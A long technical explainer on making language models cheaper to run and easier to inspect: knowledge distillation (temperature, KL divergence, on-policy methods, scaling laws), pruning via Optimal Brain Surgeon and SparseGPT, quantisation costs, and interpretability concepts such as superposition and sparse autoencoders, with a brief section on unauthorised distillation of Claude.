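# Knowledge distillation, model compression and modularisation: making large models cheaper to run and easier to inspect

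## What a large model costs to run, and what it means to inspect one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It has billions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Model compression covers methods that reduce the computing resources needed to run such a network while keeping most of its ability. Knowledge distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). Pruning removes weights or whole components, low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Modularisation divides a model into parts so that only some of them run on a given input, or an engineer can remove one with little effect on the rest.

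People use these methods mainly to save money, memory and time. Some also hope that a smaller or more modular model will be easier to understand and check. But running cost and ease of understanding are separate properties, and a method can improve one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. To see how, it helps to understand the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

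### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vector typically has 4,096 entries. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original vector plus whatever the earlier layers have added.

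Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the positions of earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function (such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Activations are all the numbers computed while the model runs, and unlike the weights, they change with every input.

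After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

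The same probabilities yield perplexity, the most common quick measure of a language model's quality. To calculate it, one averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text, then takes the exponential of that average. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four options. Because perplexity averages over a whole text, a compressed model can lose a rare skill with hardly any change in its perplexity.

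### Memory, arithmetic and traffic

The memory needed to store a model's weights is the simplest requirement to calculate. It is the number of weights times the bytes used for each. Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each and 4 GB at 4 bits. For larger models, this difference determines which hardware can hold them. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB at 16 bits, more than the 80 GB on one H100, Nvidia's widely used data-centre chip, but they fit at 4 bits because they take only 35 GB.

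Each generated token then requires arithmetic and memory traffic. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts the arithmetic at roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The chip must also read all the weights from its main memory for every token, because its arithmetic units keep very little data beside them. An H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so it takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights and 1.2 milliseconds to read 4 GB. At full speed, it would do the 16 billion operations in only 0.016 milliseconds. For a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time. *QuantSpec* (2025) points out that quantised weights help even if the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, because the chip has less data to read.

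These times are minimums, and real systems can be much slower. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured 16.13 milliseconds per token for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, where the minimum was 4.88. Much of the gap comes from the overhead of launching hundreds of small computing jobs for each token. On the slower L4 chip, where reading from memory is the bottleneck, Chen tested 4-bit weights on a similar model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They made it 1.38 times faster with one software package and 3.59 times faster with another, compared with a theoretical factor of four. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, but its results suggest that the number of bits alone doesn't predict speed.

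When the chip serves many users at once, it can read the weights once and use them for a token in every user's text. With 32 users, the 4.8 milliseconds of reading produces 32 tokens, or 0.15 milliseconds each. In Chen's tests on the H100, processing four texts at once instead of one raised the time per step only from 11.78 to 14.75 milliseconds.

Users cannot share the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that the attention heads keep for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token of text, and the chip must read each user's whole cache at every step. According to Singh's formulas, which are derived rather than measured, cache traffic with 32 users equals weight traffic once each user's text reaches about 3,800 tokens. At that length, shrinking the weights from 16 GB to 4 GB lowers the total data read per step from 32 GB to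 20 GB, which speeds up the model by a factor of at most 1.6.

The model processes all the tokens in a user's prompt in parallel and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic limits the speed of this stage, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A model with fewer weights needs less arithmetic, but merely storing the same weights in fewer bits doesn't reduce the amount required.

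The families of techniques therefore save different things:

| Family | What it changes | Memory for weights | Arithmetic per token | Weight traffic per token, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Who computes: a smaller student replaces the teacher | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Pruning and low-rank factorisation | How many weights exist | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Quantisation | How many bits each weight has | Falls | Same, unless activations lose bits too | Falls |
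| Mixture of experts (a router picks a few sub-networks for each token) | How many weights each token uses | Does not fall | Falls | Falls |

The savings in the pruning row require a storage format and a chip that can skip zeros scattered through a matrix. Low-rank factorisation needs no such support, because ordinary software can multiply by the two smaller matrices that replace the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while two factors with an inner dimension of 512 hold 4.2 million in total.

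### Two senses of inspection

Inspecting a model can mean finding out how it computes its answers (interpretability) or checking whether it meets stated requirements (auditing).

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Researchers must know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. To do this, they break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. One of the paper's examples is a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). It used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

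In principle, an audit does not require examining a model's internals. Suppose a pharmacy requires that its chatbot refuse to give children's doses in at least 999 of 1,000 test conversations. An auditor can run the conversations and count the refusals. Conversely, a complete account of how the chatbot adds numbers would be good interpretability, but the pharmacy would learn nothing from it about doses. However, if a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger that no test contains, the tests will not reveal the problem, and examining the internals might.

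Making a model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make either kind of inspection easier. Elhage and colleagues describe a case where the two goals conflict inside a single attention head. The head uses one matrix to extract information and another to write it out, and a person can see their whole effect more clearly by multiplying them into one matrix. With a head size of 128 and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the separate matrices hold about one million weights in total, while the product performs exactly the same computation with 16.8 million, sixteen times as many.

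### What inspectors look for

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that the vector at a given layer is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. If every feature had its own neuron, inspecting a model would mostly mean labelling its neurons. Some neurons come close to this and respond to only one concept; these are called monosemantic. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so the same neuron might fire for both French text and dogs.

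The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one number. Suppose "dog" adds 1 to the number and "French" subtracts 1. A later layer with ReLUs can then read a positive value as "dog" and a negative one as "French". The scheme fails only on French texts about dogs, where the contributions cancel and neither feature seems present. If each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, this happens in one text in 10,000. However, a purely linear readout of the same number can recover at most half the variance of either feature, so a linear test could suggest that a feature is barely present when the network can read it almost perfectly.

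Networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but it isn't their only cause. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions remain perpendicular.

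A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network for undoing superposition. It might rewrite a vector of 4,096 activations as a list of 65,000 dictionary entries, only about fifty of them nonzero, and it is trained to rebuild the original vector from those few. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a given entry and labels it, say, "French". The labels need care because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

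An inspector can learn what a model represents from its features. A circuit is the subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, if a text introduces someone as "Tamsin Okoro" and later says "Tamsin" again, two attention heads in a small transformer can supply the surname. An early head marks each token with the token before it, so "Okoro" is marked "preceded by Tamsin". A later head finds that mark and copies the token carrying it.

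Ablation tests such an explanation by switching off part of the model. If the account of the two heads is right, the probability of "Okoro" should fall sharply when the early head's output is set to zero, but not when an unrelated head's output is. This is stronger evidence than a readout, because activations can contain information that the model never uses.

### Would a smaller model be easier to read?

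Compression may make a model easier to inspect, mainly because a smaller model has fewer interactions to trace. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, and because every block adds to the same residual stream, any block can affect any later one. That gives 2,016 possible pairs, and halving the number of layers reduces this to 496. Interpretability researchers have long worked with small models for this reason. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Modularisation can also make inspection easier. If a module depends little on the others, an inspector can study it alone, or remove it and see which abilities the model loses.

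This argument applies to some techniques better than others. Quantisation doesn't reduce the number of parts, because it leaves every layer, head and neuron in place. A mixture of experts usually has more parts in total than an ordinary model with the same running cost, and the hope is that it will still be easier to inspect because each token uses few of them.

Superposition is a reason to doubt that smaller models are easier to inspect. Elhage and colleagues suggest in their toy-model paper that a small network may be noisily simulating a larger, sparser one in which each feature would have its own neuron. On that view, the larger network would be easier to read, and shrinking a model would pack the same features into fewer neurons. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) find in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when a model packs many features into a narrow space, the interference between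 them (the squared overlap of their directions) is inversely proportional to the width, so halving the width doubles the interference. They also found signs of strong superposition in four families of open models, though that evidence concerns the matrix that produces the logits, not the layers in between.

Smaller models are not necessarily more tangled. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) compares two hypothetical models with the same number of weights and similar performance, one of which is wider and shallower and has half as many neurons in total. If both represent the same features, the wider model must pack twice as many into each neuron. That works only if the features are rarer, but their rarity depends on the data, which is the same for both models. So either the two models don't represent the same features, or the theory of superposition is not quite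 right.

A compressed model may also lose some of its features. The toy networks dropped three of their five features when those features were common, and packed them in when they were rare. A compressed language model could do either, or some of each. Dropping features leaves less for an inspector to find, while packing them more tightly keeps the same contents but makes them harder to read.

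## Distillation: training a small model to imitate a large one

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher, whereas pruning and quantisation alter the existing model. The student has its own weights, usually in fewer or narrower layers, and engineers choose its size before training. It copies only the teacher's behaviour, learning to produce roughly the same output for the same input. Engineers also use this kind of training to repair a model after pruning or quantisation, with the original as the teacher.

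Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the idea in 2006 as a way to replace ensembles, by training one small model to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of many models, which usually makes it more accurate than any one of them but takes many times as much computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed this into the method that most later work builds on. They started from the probabilities that a trained classifier gives to wrong answers, which contain information that the correct label does not. For example, a photograph of a BMW may get only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times its probability of being a carrot.

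### The loss and the temperature

Suppose a text begins "The soup was too" and only three words can follow. The teacher's logits are 4 for "hot", 2 for "salty" and 0 for "loud", which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually comes next in the text, say "hot". It raises the student's probability for that word and lowers the probabilities of the other two. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities that "salty" would have been reasonable, and that it is about seven times as likely as "loud". Similarly, *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that if several classes have high probabilities for an image, the image probably lies near the boundary between them.

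But probabilities close to zero have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues divide all the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax, in both the teacher and the student. At τ = 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The words keep the same order, but the two less likely ones now have a third of the probability instead of 13%. After training, the student runs at the normal temperature of 1.

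Training reduces the KL divergence between the two distributions. For teacher probabilities *p* and student probabilities *q*, this is the sum over all words of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. A student that swapped the last two words would give 0.016 to "salty" and 0.117 to "loud". Its ordinary loss on the label "hot" would be 0.143, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, because both give "hot" a probability of 0.867. But its KL divergence would be 0.203 rather than zero, so distillation corrects the mistake.

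The full loss combines both kinds of training:

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary next-word loss + λ × τ² × KL divergence from teacher to student

The weight λ sets the mix, and at λ = 1 the student learns from the teacher alone. The factor τ² is there because raising the temperature would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence relative to the ordinary text. Without it, the gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes each of the student's logits, is (*q* − *p*)/τ. At high temperatures *q* − *p* also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of about τ². In the example, the swapped student's KL divergence falls to 0.155 at τ = 2, but multiplying by four gives 0.62, three times the value at τ = 1.

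The best settings depend on the task. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the teacher's probabilities. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of λ made little difference above 0.5 unless the teacher was weak, and that a temperature of τ = 1 worked best. Temperatures above 3 made students worse, especially small ones. The researchers argue that the teacher's probabilities for text are informative without softening because a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, whereas a picture of a digit has one correct label.

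### The first experiments

Hinton and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits. A network with two layers of 1,200 neurons made 67 errors on the test images, while one with two layers of 800 neurons, and about half as many weights, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the larger one's probabilities at τ = 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network was trained with regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising the training data) and slightly shifted copies of the images, while the small network that made 146 errors was trained with neither. The student was also trained without them, but it gained most of their benefit through the teacher.

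They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of these errors came from a single learned parameter that biased the student against answering "3". After they raised this parameter to a value tuned on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, though it had never trained on one. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

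In a speech recognition experiment, an ensemble of ten networks, each with about 85 million weights, classified 61.1% of short audio frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for one ordinary network. A single student the size of one of those networks reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the improvement with a tenth of the ensemble's computation.

### Matching logits, activations or text

Caruana's group had trained the student to match the teacher's logits by minimising the squared difference between them. Hinton and colleagues showed that their method becomes equivalent to this at very high temperatures, provided that each set of logits averages zero. At lower temperatures, the loss largely ignores logits far below the average. Ordinary training barely constrains those logits, so they can be mostly noise, and ignoring them may help a small student that has no capacity to spare. When Hinton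 and colleagues cut the digit student to 30 neurons per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 clearly worked best. With 300 or more neurons per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

A student can also learn to match the teacher's hidden activations. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) cites FitNets, a 2015 method of this kind. An engineer first pairs student layers with teacher layers. The student's activation vectors are usually shorter, so an extra matrix converts them to the teacher's length. Training minimises the difference between the converted vectors and the teacher's, and the engineer then discards the matrix. This variant requires access to the teacher's internals. It directly trains the student's activations to resemble the teacher's, whereas a student trained to match only the outputs may compute them differently.

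Storing a language model's full output distribution for a student to match takes a lot of space. With the 32,168-token vocabulary that Busbridge and colleagues used, the teacher's probabilities take up about 129 KB for each token of text, or 129 petabytes for a trillion tokens. Engineers can instead run the teacher alongside the student, or store only the largest probabilities. Keeping the top 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11, but mixing in some ordinary training (λ = 0.7) brought it back to within 0.01 of full distillation. Matching the distributions also requires the teacher and the student to divide text into the same tokens.

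Sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush proposed in 2016, avoids these requirements. The teacher writes complete answers, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made small models from its reasoning model R1 this way. But each text shows only one word at each position, so the student can learn the teacher's probabilities only from how often words appear across many texts. In the soup example, "loud" would appear about once in 63 samples. If the teacher always writes its most likely word, the alternatives never appear. Busbridge and colleagues tested a closely related case, in which students learned only the teacher's top choice at each position of an existing text. Those students became overconfident, giving their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justified.

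### Training on the student's own text

In all these variants, the student trains on text written by people or by the teacher, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. Suppose each token it writes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one the teacher would never choose. After 1,000 tokens, there is a 63% chance that the student has written at least one such token. From then on, it is continuing a text unlike any it trained on, which makes further errors more likely.

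*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) connects this problem to an older result about machines that learn by imitating an expert. If the learner errs at a rate of ε in situations the expert would reach, its total error over *T* steps can grow in the worst case as ε × *T*², because one early mistake can lead to errors at every later step. If the learner can consult the expert in the situations it reaches itself, the total error grows more slowly, as long as the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

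On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the improved student then writes new answers. Suppose the student makes a mistake in the third step of a maths problem. The teacher's own solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show how to continue from there, but the teacher's probabilities at that point may favour a correction. This method takes more computing time than training on stored text, mainly because the student has to write each answer one token at a time. The teacher can process the finished answer in parallel.

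### Forward and reverse KL

A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, so it matters which errors the loss penalises most. The KL divergence described above, called forward KL, weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that gives low probability to a word the teacher often uses. Reverse KL, the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*), weights each word by the student's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that often uses a word the teacher rarely does.

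For example, suppose that the teacher gives two good words a probability of 0.49 each and a bad word 0.02. Suppose also that the student is too limited to copy this, and can only spread its probability evenly or concentrate on one word:

| Student | First good word | Second good word | Bad word | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

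The spread student has the lower forward KL, even though it produces the bad word a third of the time. The concentrated student rarely produces the bad word but also almost never produces one of the good ones, and it has the lower reverse KL.

On-policy distillation often uses reverse KL, partly because text written by the student is already a sample from *q*. But the choice of divergence is independent of who writes the text. Song and Zheng describe a 2024 method called GKD that varies both the share of student-written text and the divergence. Busbridge and colleagues compared the divergences on existing text, distilling a model of 1.82 billion parameters into one of 546 million. Forward KL gave a lower loss (2.42) than reverse KL (2.70). However, they measured how well the student predicted ordinary text, which forward KL trains for almost directly, so the result doesn't settle which divergence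 produces a student that writes better answers.

### Where on-policy distillation works and where it fails

*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation at Alibaba Cloud. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning (training by rewards) on maths or programming. The students were larger, so the experiment tested how well abilities transfer and did not make any model cheaper to run. On seven sets of competition maths problems, the teacher averaged 56.1%. Standard on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-8B from 26.0% to 51.0% and Qwen3-14B from 27.3% to 56.2%. It helped much less with programming, where Qwen3-8B rose from 41.0% to 43.9%, compared with the teacher's 55.4%.

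Hou and colleagues got better results when they instead trained the students on the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher's probabilities, ignoring changes that had reversed direction partway through the teacher's training. Qwen3-8B then reached 56.1% in maths and 53.3% in programming. They used one of the seven maths sets to choose which version of each student to report, so the maths averages are probably a little too high for all the methods.

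The teacher's guidance can fail even if the teacher is much better than the student. Song and Zheng note that a capable teacher can give misleading probabilities when the student's text so far contains a mistake. Versions that save compute by scoring only the token the student wrote have another problem. Training can make a bad token less likely, but it gives the student little direct push towards a good alternative that it almost never produces. Some newer methods therefore also include the teacher's most likely alternatives.

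Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, studied why some students stop improving. A 1.5-billion-parameter student improved substantially with a teacher of its own size that had been through reinforcement learning, but learned little from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with higher benchmark scores. A 7-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern with teachers of 7 and 14 billion parameters. According to the paper, a large disagreement between student and teacher can produce little learning, because the size of the update also depends on how strongly the student's weights respond to the disagreement and whether the corrections at different positions reinforce or cancel one another. The larger teachers' strongest corrections fell more often on technical content such as digits, while those of the reinforcement-trained teachers fell more often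 on the openings of sentences and on words that steer the reasoning.

Other students degenerate into incoherent text. Correcting a student's prediction at one position also changes its predictions elsewhere, because they all depend on the same weights. If those changes make the student's next answers worse, the teacher has to guide it from worse starting points, which can make the student worse still. Hong and colleagues found that training the student on the teacher's prefixes first helped. In their experiments with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on competition maths, this did not significantly improve accuracy at first, but on-policy distillation afterwards produced substantial gains. Without this first step, on-policy distillation could make the student's writing worse.

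### A scaling law for distillation

Google, Nvidia and Apple have all used distillation to make their smaller language models more capable, but another group reported that ordinary training produced better small models. To find out when distillation pays, Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at τ = 1. The researchers measured loss as cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of perplexity, and fitted a law to 697 training runs:

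student loss = teacher loss + *g* × (*A*/*N*^0.32 + *B*/*D*^0.64)^0.76

Here *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *A* and *B* are constants. As in ordinary scaling laws, the bracket shrinks when the student is larger or sees more text. The multiplier *g* captures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

*g* = (teacher loss)^−2.55 × (1 + (*r*/1.315)^11.1)^−47

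The ratio *r* compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. If the two are equal, the second factor in *g* is about 0.1. It rises to about 0.5 when the teacher's loss is 10% lower, and to about 0.8 when it is 20% lower. Imitation therefore gets much harder as the gap between the teacher and an ordinarily trained student grows.

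The law fits the measured losses to within about 1%, including those of models stronger than the ones used to fit it. The teacher's size and training data matter only because they affect its loss, so a small teacher trained for longer is as useful as a large one with the same loss, and it takes less compute to run.

#### The capacity gap

The law implies that a better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. A better teacher lowers the law's first term but raises *g*, and eventually *g* rises by more than the first term falls. Busbridge and colleagues observed this gap directly, and found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew with the teacher's ability in every case they tested.

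They also proved that the effect occurs in a simplified mathematical setting. As an illustration, suppose that the correct answer combines four patterns, each with a strength of 1, and that the squares of all the strengths in a model can add up to at most 2. A teacher that can represent only the first two patterns learns both at full strength, and its error (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 1.41. A teacher that can represent all four learns each at a strength of 0.71, and its error is only 0.59. A student that can represent only the first two patterns has an error of 1.41 if it copies the weaker teacher but 1.47 if it copies the stronger one, because the stronger teacher is less accurate on those two patterns.

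In experiments with small networks, a student's accuracy also fell once the teacher exceeded a certain width. The same happened when a teacher of fixed width trained on more data, so the gap depends on both the teacher's size and how much it has learned. Busbridge and colleagues mention that earlier research addressed the gap by stopping the teacher's training early or by distilling through a model of intermediate size.

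#### When distillation is worth the computing cost

Distillation can require three kinds of computation: training the student, running the teacher to produce probabilities, and training the teacher. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter student trains on 100 billion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Running a 7-billion-parameter teacher over the same text adds 1.4 × 10²¹. Training that teacher on 140 billion tokens adds 5.9 × 10²¹, which brings the total to about thirteen times the computation needed to train the student alone. The same amount of computation could train the student without distillation on 1.3 trillion tokens.

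Busbridge and colleagues used their law to find the best possible student for each budget:

| Costs counted besides training the student | Better at moderate budgets | At very large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | Distillation | About equal |
| Running the teacher | Distillation | About equal |
| Training the teacher | Ordinary training | About equal |
| Training and running the teacher | Ordinary training | About equal |

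If engineers need only one student and have no teacher, ordinary training is the better use of the whole budget. Distillation makes sense if a suitable teacher already exists, or if they will also use the teacher for other students or as a product. Even then, it beats ordinary training only up to some budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, the two methods end up about equal because distillation doesn't change which functions the student's weights can represent. With enough text, ordinary training also finds the best of those functions, and distillation produces a worse student unless the teacher is ideal.

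The law may not hold for sequence-level or on-policy distillation, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities on existing text. Most of the models scored close to chance on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about reasoning. Its results also conflict with an earlier finding in image recognition that very long distillation works best. Busbridge and colleagues could not identify the reason, but they mostly used new text, whereas the image study reused a small set of examples many times.

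### Why a student learns more from a teacher

Researchers have not agreed on why distillation works. Hinton and colleagues attribute it to the information in the ratios between small probabilities, which others call dark knowledge. The student's ability to recognise threes without having seen any is strong evidence for this, because its only information about them came from the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues' temperature results also fit this explanation, since students did worse at temperatures that distorted the ratios.

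Menon and colleagues (2020) instead emphasised noise in the training data. A training text shows only one of many possible continuations, while the teacher assigns a probability to each, so a student can reach a good estimate from fewer examples. This explanation fits the scaling results well, because distillation brought students to a low loss sooner without lowering the best loss they could reach.

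Mobahi and colleagues (2020) propose a third explanation, that distillation acts as regularisation. Self-distillation supports this view. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes how a student with the same architecture as its teacher can outperform it, which the extra knowledge of a larger model cannot explain. These explanations are compatible, and their importance may differ between tasks.

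The student often imitates the teacher poorly. Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that distillation often improves a student's accuracy on new data even though its probabilities still differ considerably from the teacher's. Other studies cited by Busbridge and colleagues found that students can exaggerate the teacher's confidence and amplify its small errors. An auditor who has tested the teacher therefore can't assume that the results hold for the student, even if the two models have similar average scores.

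### Copying without permission

Sequence-level distillation needs only text, so anyone with access to a model's answers can train a student on them, even if the provider keeps the weights and probabilities secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It also called distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to US lawmakers in February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, which also notes that the American companies face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening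 our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that the amount of harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99%. According to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, and the figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Both the accusations and the reduction rest on the companies' own accounts.

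## Pruning and low-rank factorisation: removing parts of a trained model

To prune a trained model, engineers must decide which weights to remove. They use a formula to estimate how much damage deleting each weight would do, because testing each deletion separately would take 8 billion tests for an 8-billion-parameter model. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Better estimates date back to work around 1990 on small networks, the largest of which had about 10,000 parameters.

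### The cost of removing one weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced this approach in *Optimal Brain Damage*. Hassibi and Stork generalised it in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, and called their version Optimal Brain Surgeon. Both methods approximate the loss near the trained weights. If δ is the list of changes to the weights, then

change in loss ≈ *g*ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

Here *g* is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. The diagonal entries of *H* give the curvature of the loss for each weight alone, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and only the second term remains.

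Removing a weight of value *w* means changing it by −*w*. The other weights can then move to limit the damage, and the task is to find the changes that raise the loss least. The standard method for such problems, a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives the equation *H*δ = −λ*e*, where *e* has a 1 in the removed weight's position and zeros elsewhere. The best δ is therefore −λ times the removed weight's column of the inverse matrix *H*⁻¹. If *d* is the diagonal entry in that column, the removed weight changes by −λ*d*. This must equal −*w*, so λ = *w*/*d*. Substituting back gives the two formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon:

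cost of removal = *w*² / (2*d*)

change to all the weights = −(*w*/*d*) × the removed weight's column of *H*⁻¹

For example, suppose a network has three weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, each with a curvature of 1. The inputs to the first two nearly always rise and fall together, so those weights have an interaction of 0.9, while the third interacts with neither. Magnitude pruning removes the third weight, which raises the loss by 0.125. But *d* is 5.26 for the first weight, so removing that weight raises the loss by only 0.095 if the second weight is increased from 1 to 1.9 to largely compensate. Without that correction, the loss would rise by 0.5.

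Optimal Brain Damage simplifies the calculation by setting every interaction between weights to zero. The predicted rise in loss from deleting a weight is then half the curvature times *w*², and the method makes no correction to the other weights. In the example, it also removes the third weight. Le Cun and colleagues made this simplification because even their network of about 2,600 parameters had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries. When they pruned this network, which recognised handwritten digits, the predicted rise in loss matched the real one for roughly the first 800 deletions. After that the predictions were too low, partly because the neglected interactions added up. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters and keep almost the same performance.

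Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they examined. They trained a nine-weight network on exclusive-or (which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true) from several starting points. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a suitable weight every time. In the example they describe in detail, each of the other methods removed a weight whose loss retraining could not repair.

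They also hoped that pruning would make networks intelligible. On a benchmark whose answers follow logical rules, they cut a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy, and argued that existing methods could recover the rules from the remaining weights. This is plausible for 14 weights, but a language model neuron with 4,096 inputs still has 2,048 after losing half its weights, far too many for a person to trace.

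The formula also relies on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in large models. It assumes that the gradient is zero, which *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) notes may not be true in practice. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the formula is valid only for removing one weight at a time and recomputing the Hessian after each removal. Removing many weights in one step means assuming that they don't interact.

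### SparseGPT and Wanda

The full Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) avoid computing it by treating each weight matrix as a separate problem. They run calibration data through the model, record the inputs *X* that reach a matrix *W*, and try to keep its outputs *WX* nearly the same after pruning. The squared error in the outputs is quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact for this smaller problem.

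Each row of the matrix produces one output independently of the others. All the rows share the same Hessian, which depends only on the inputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the Hessian has 4,096 by 4,096 entries. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) gives it as twice the table of products between inputs. The factor of two cancels the half in the error formula, so Frantar and Alistarh omit both.

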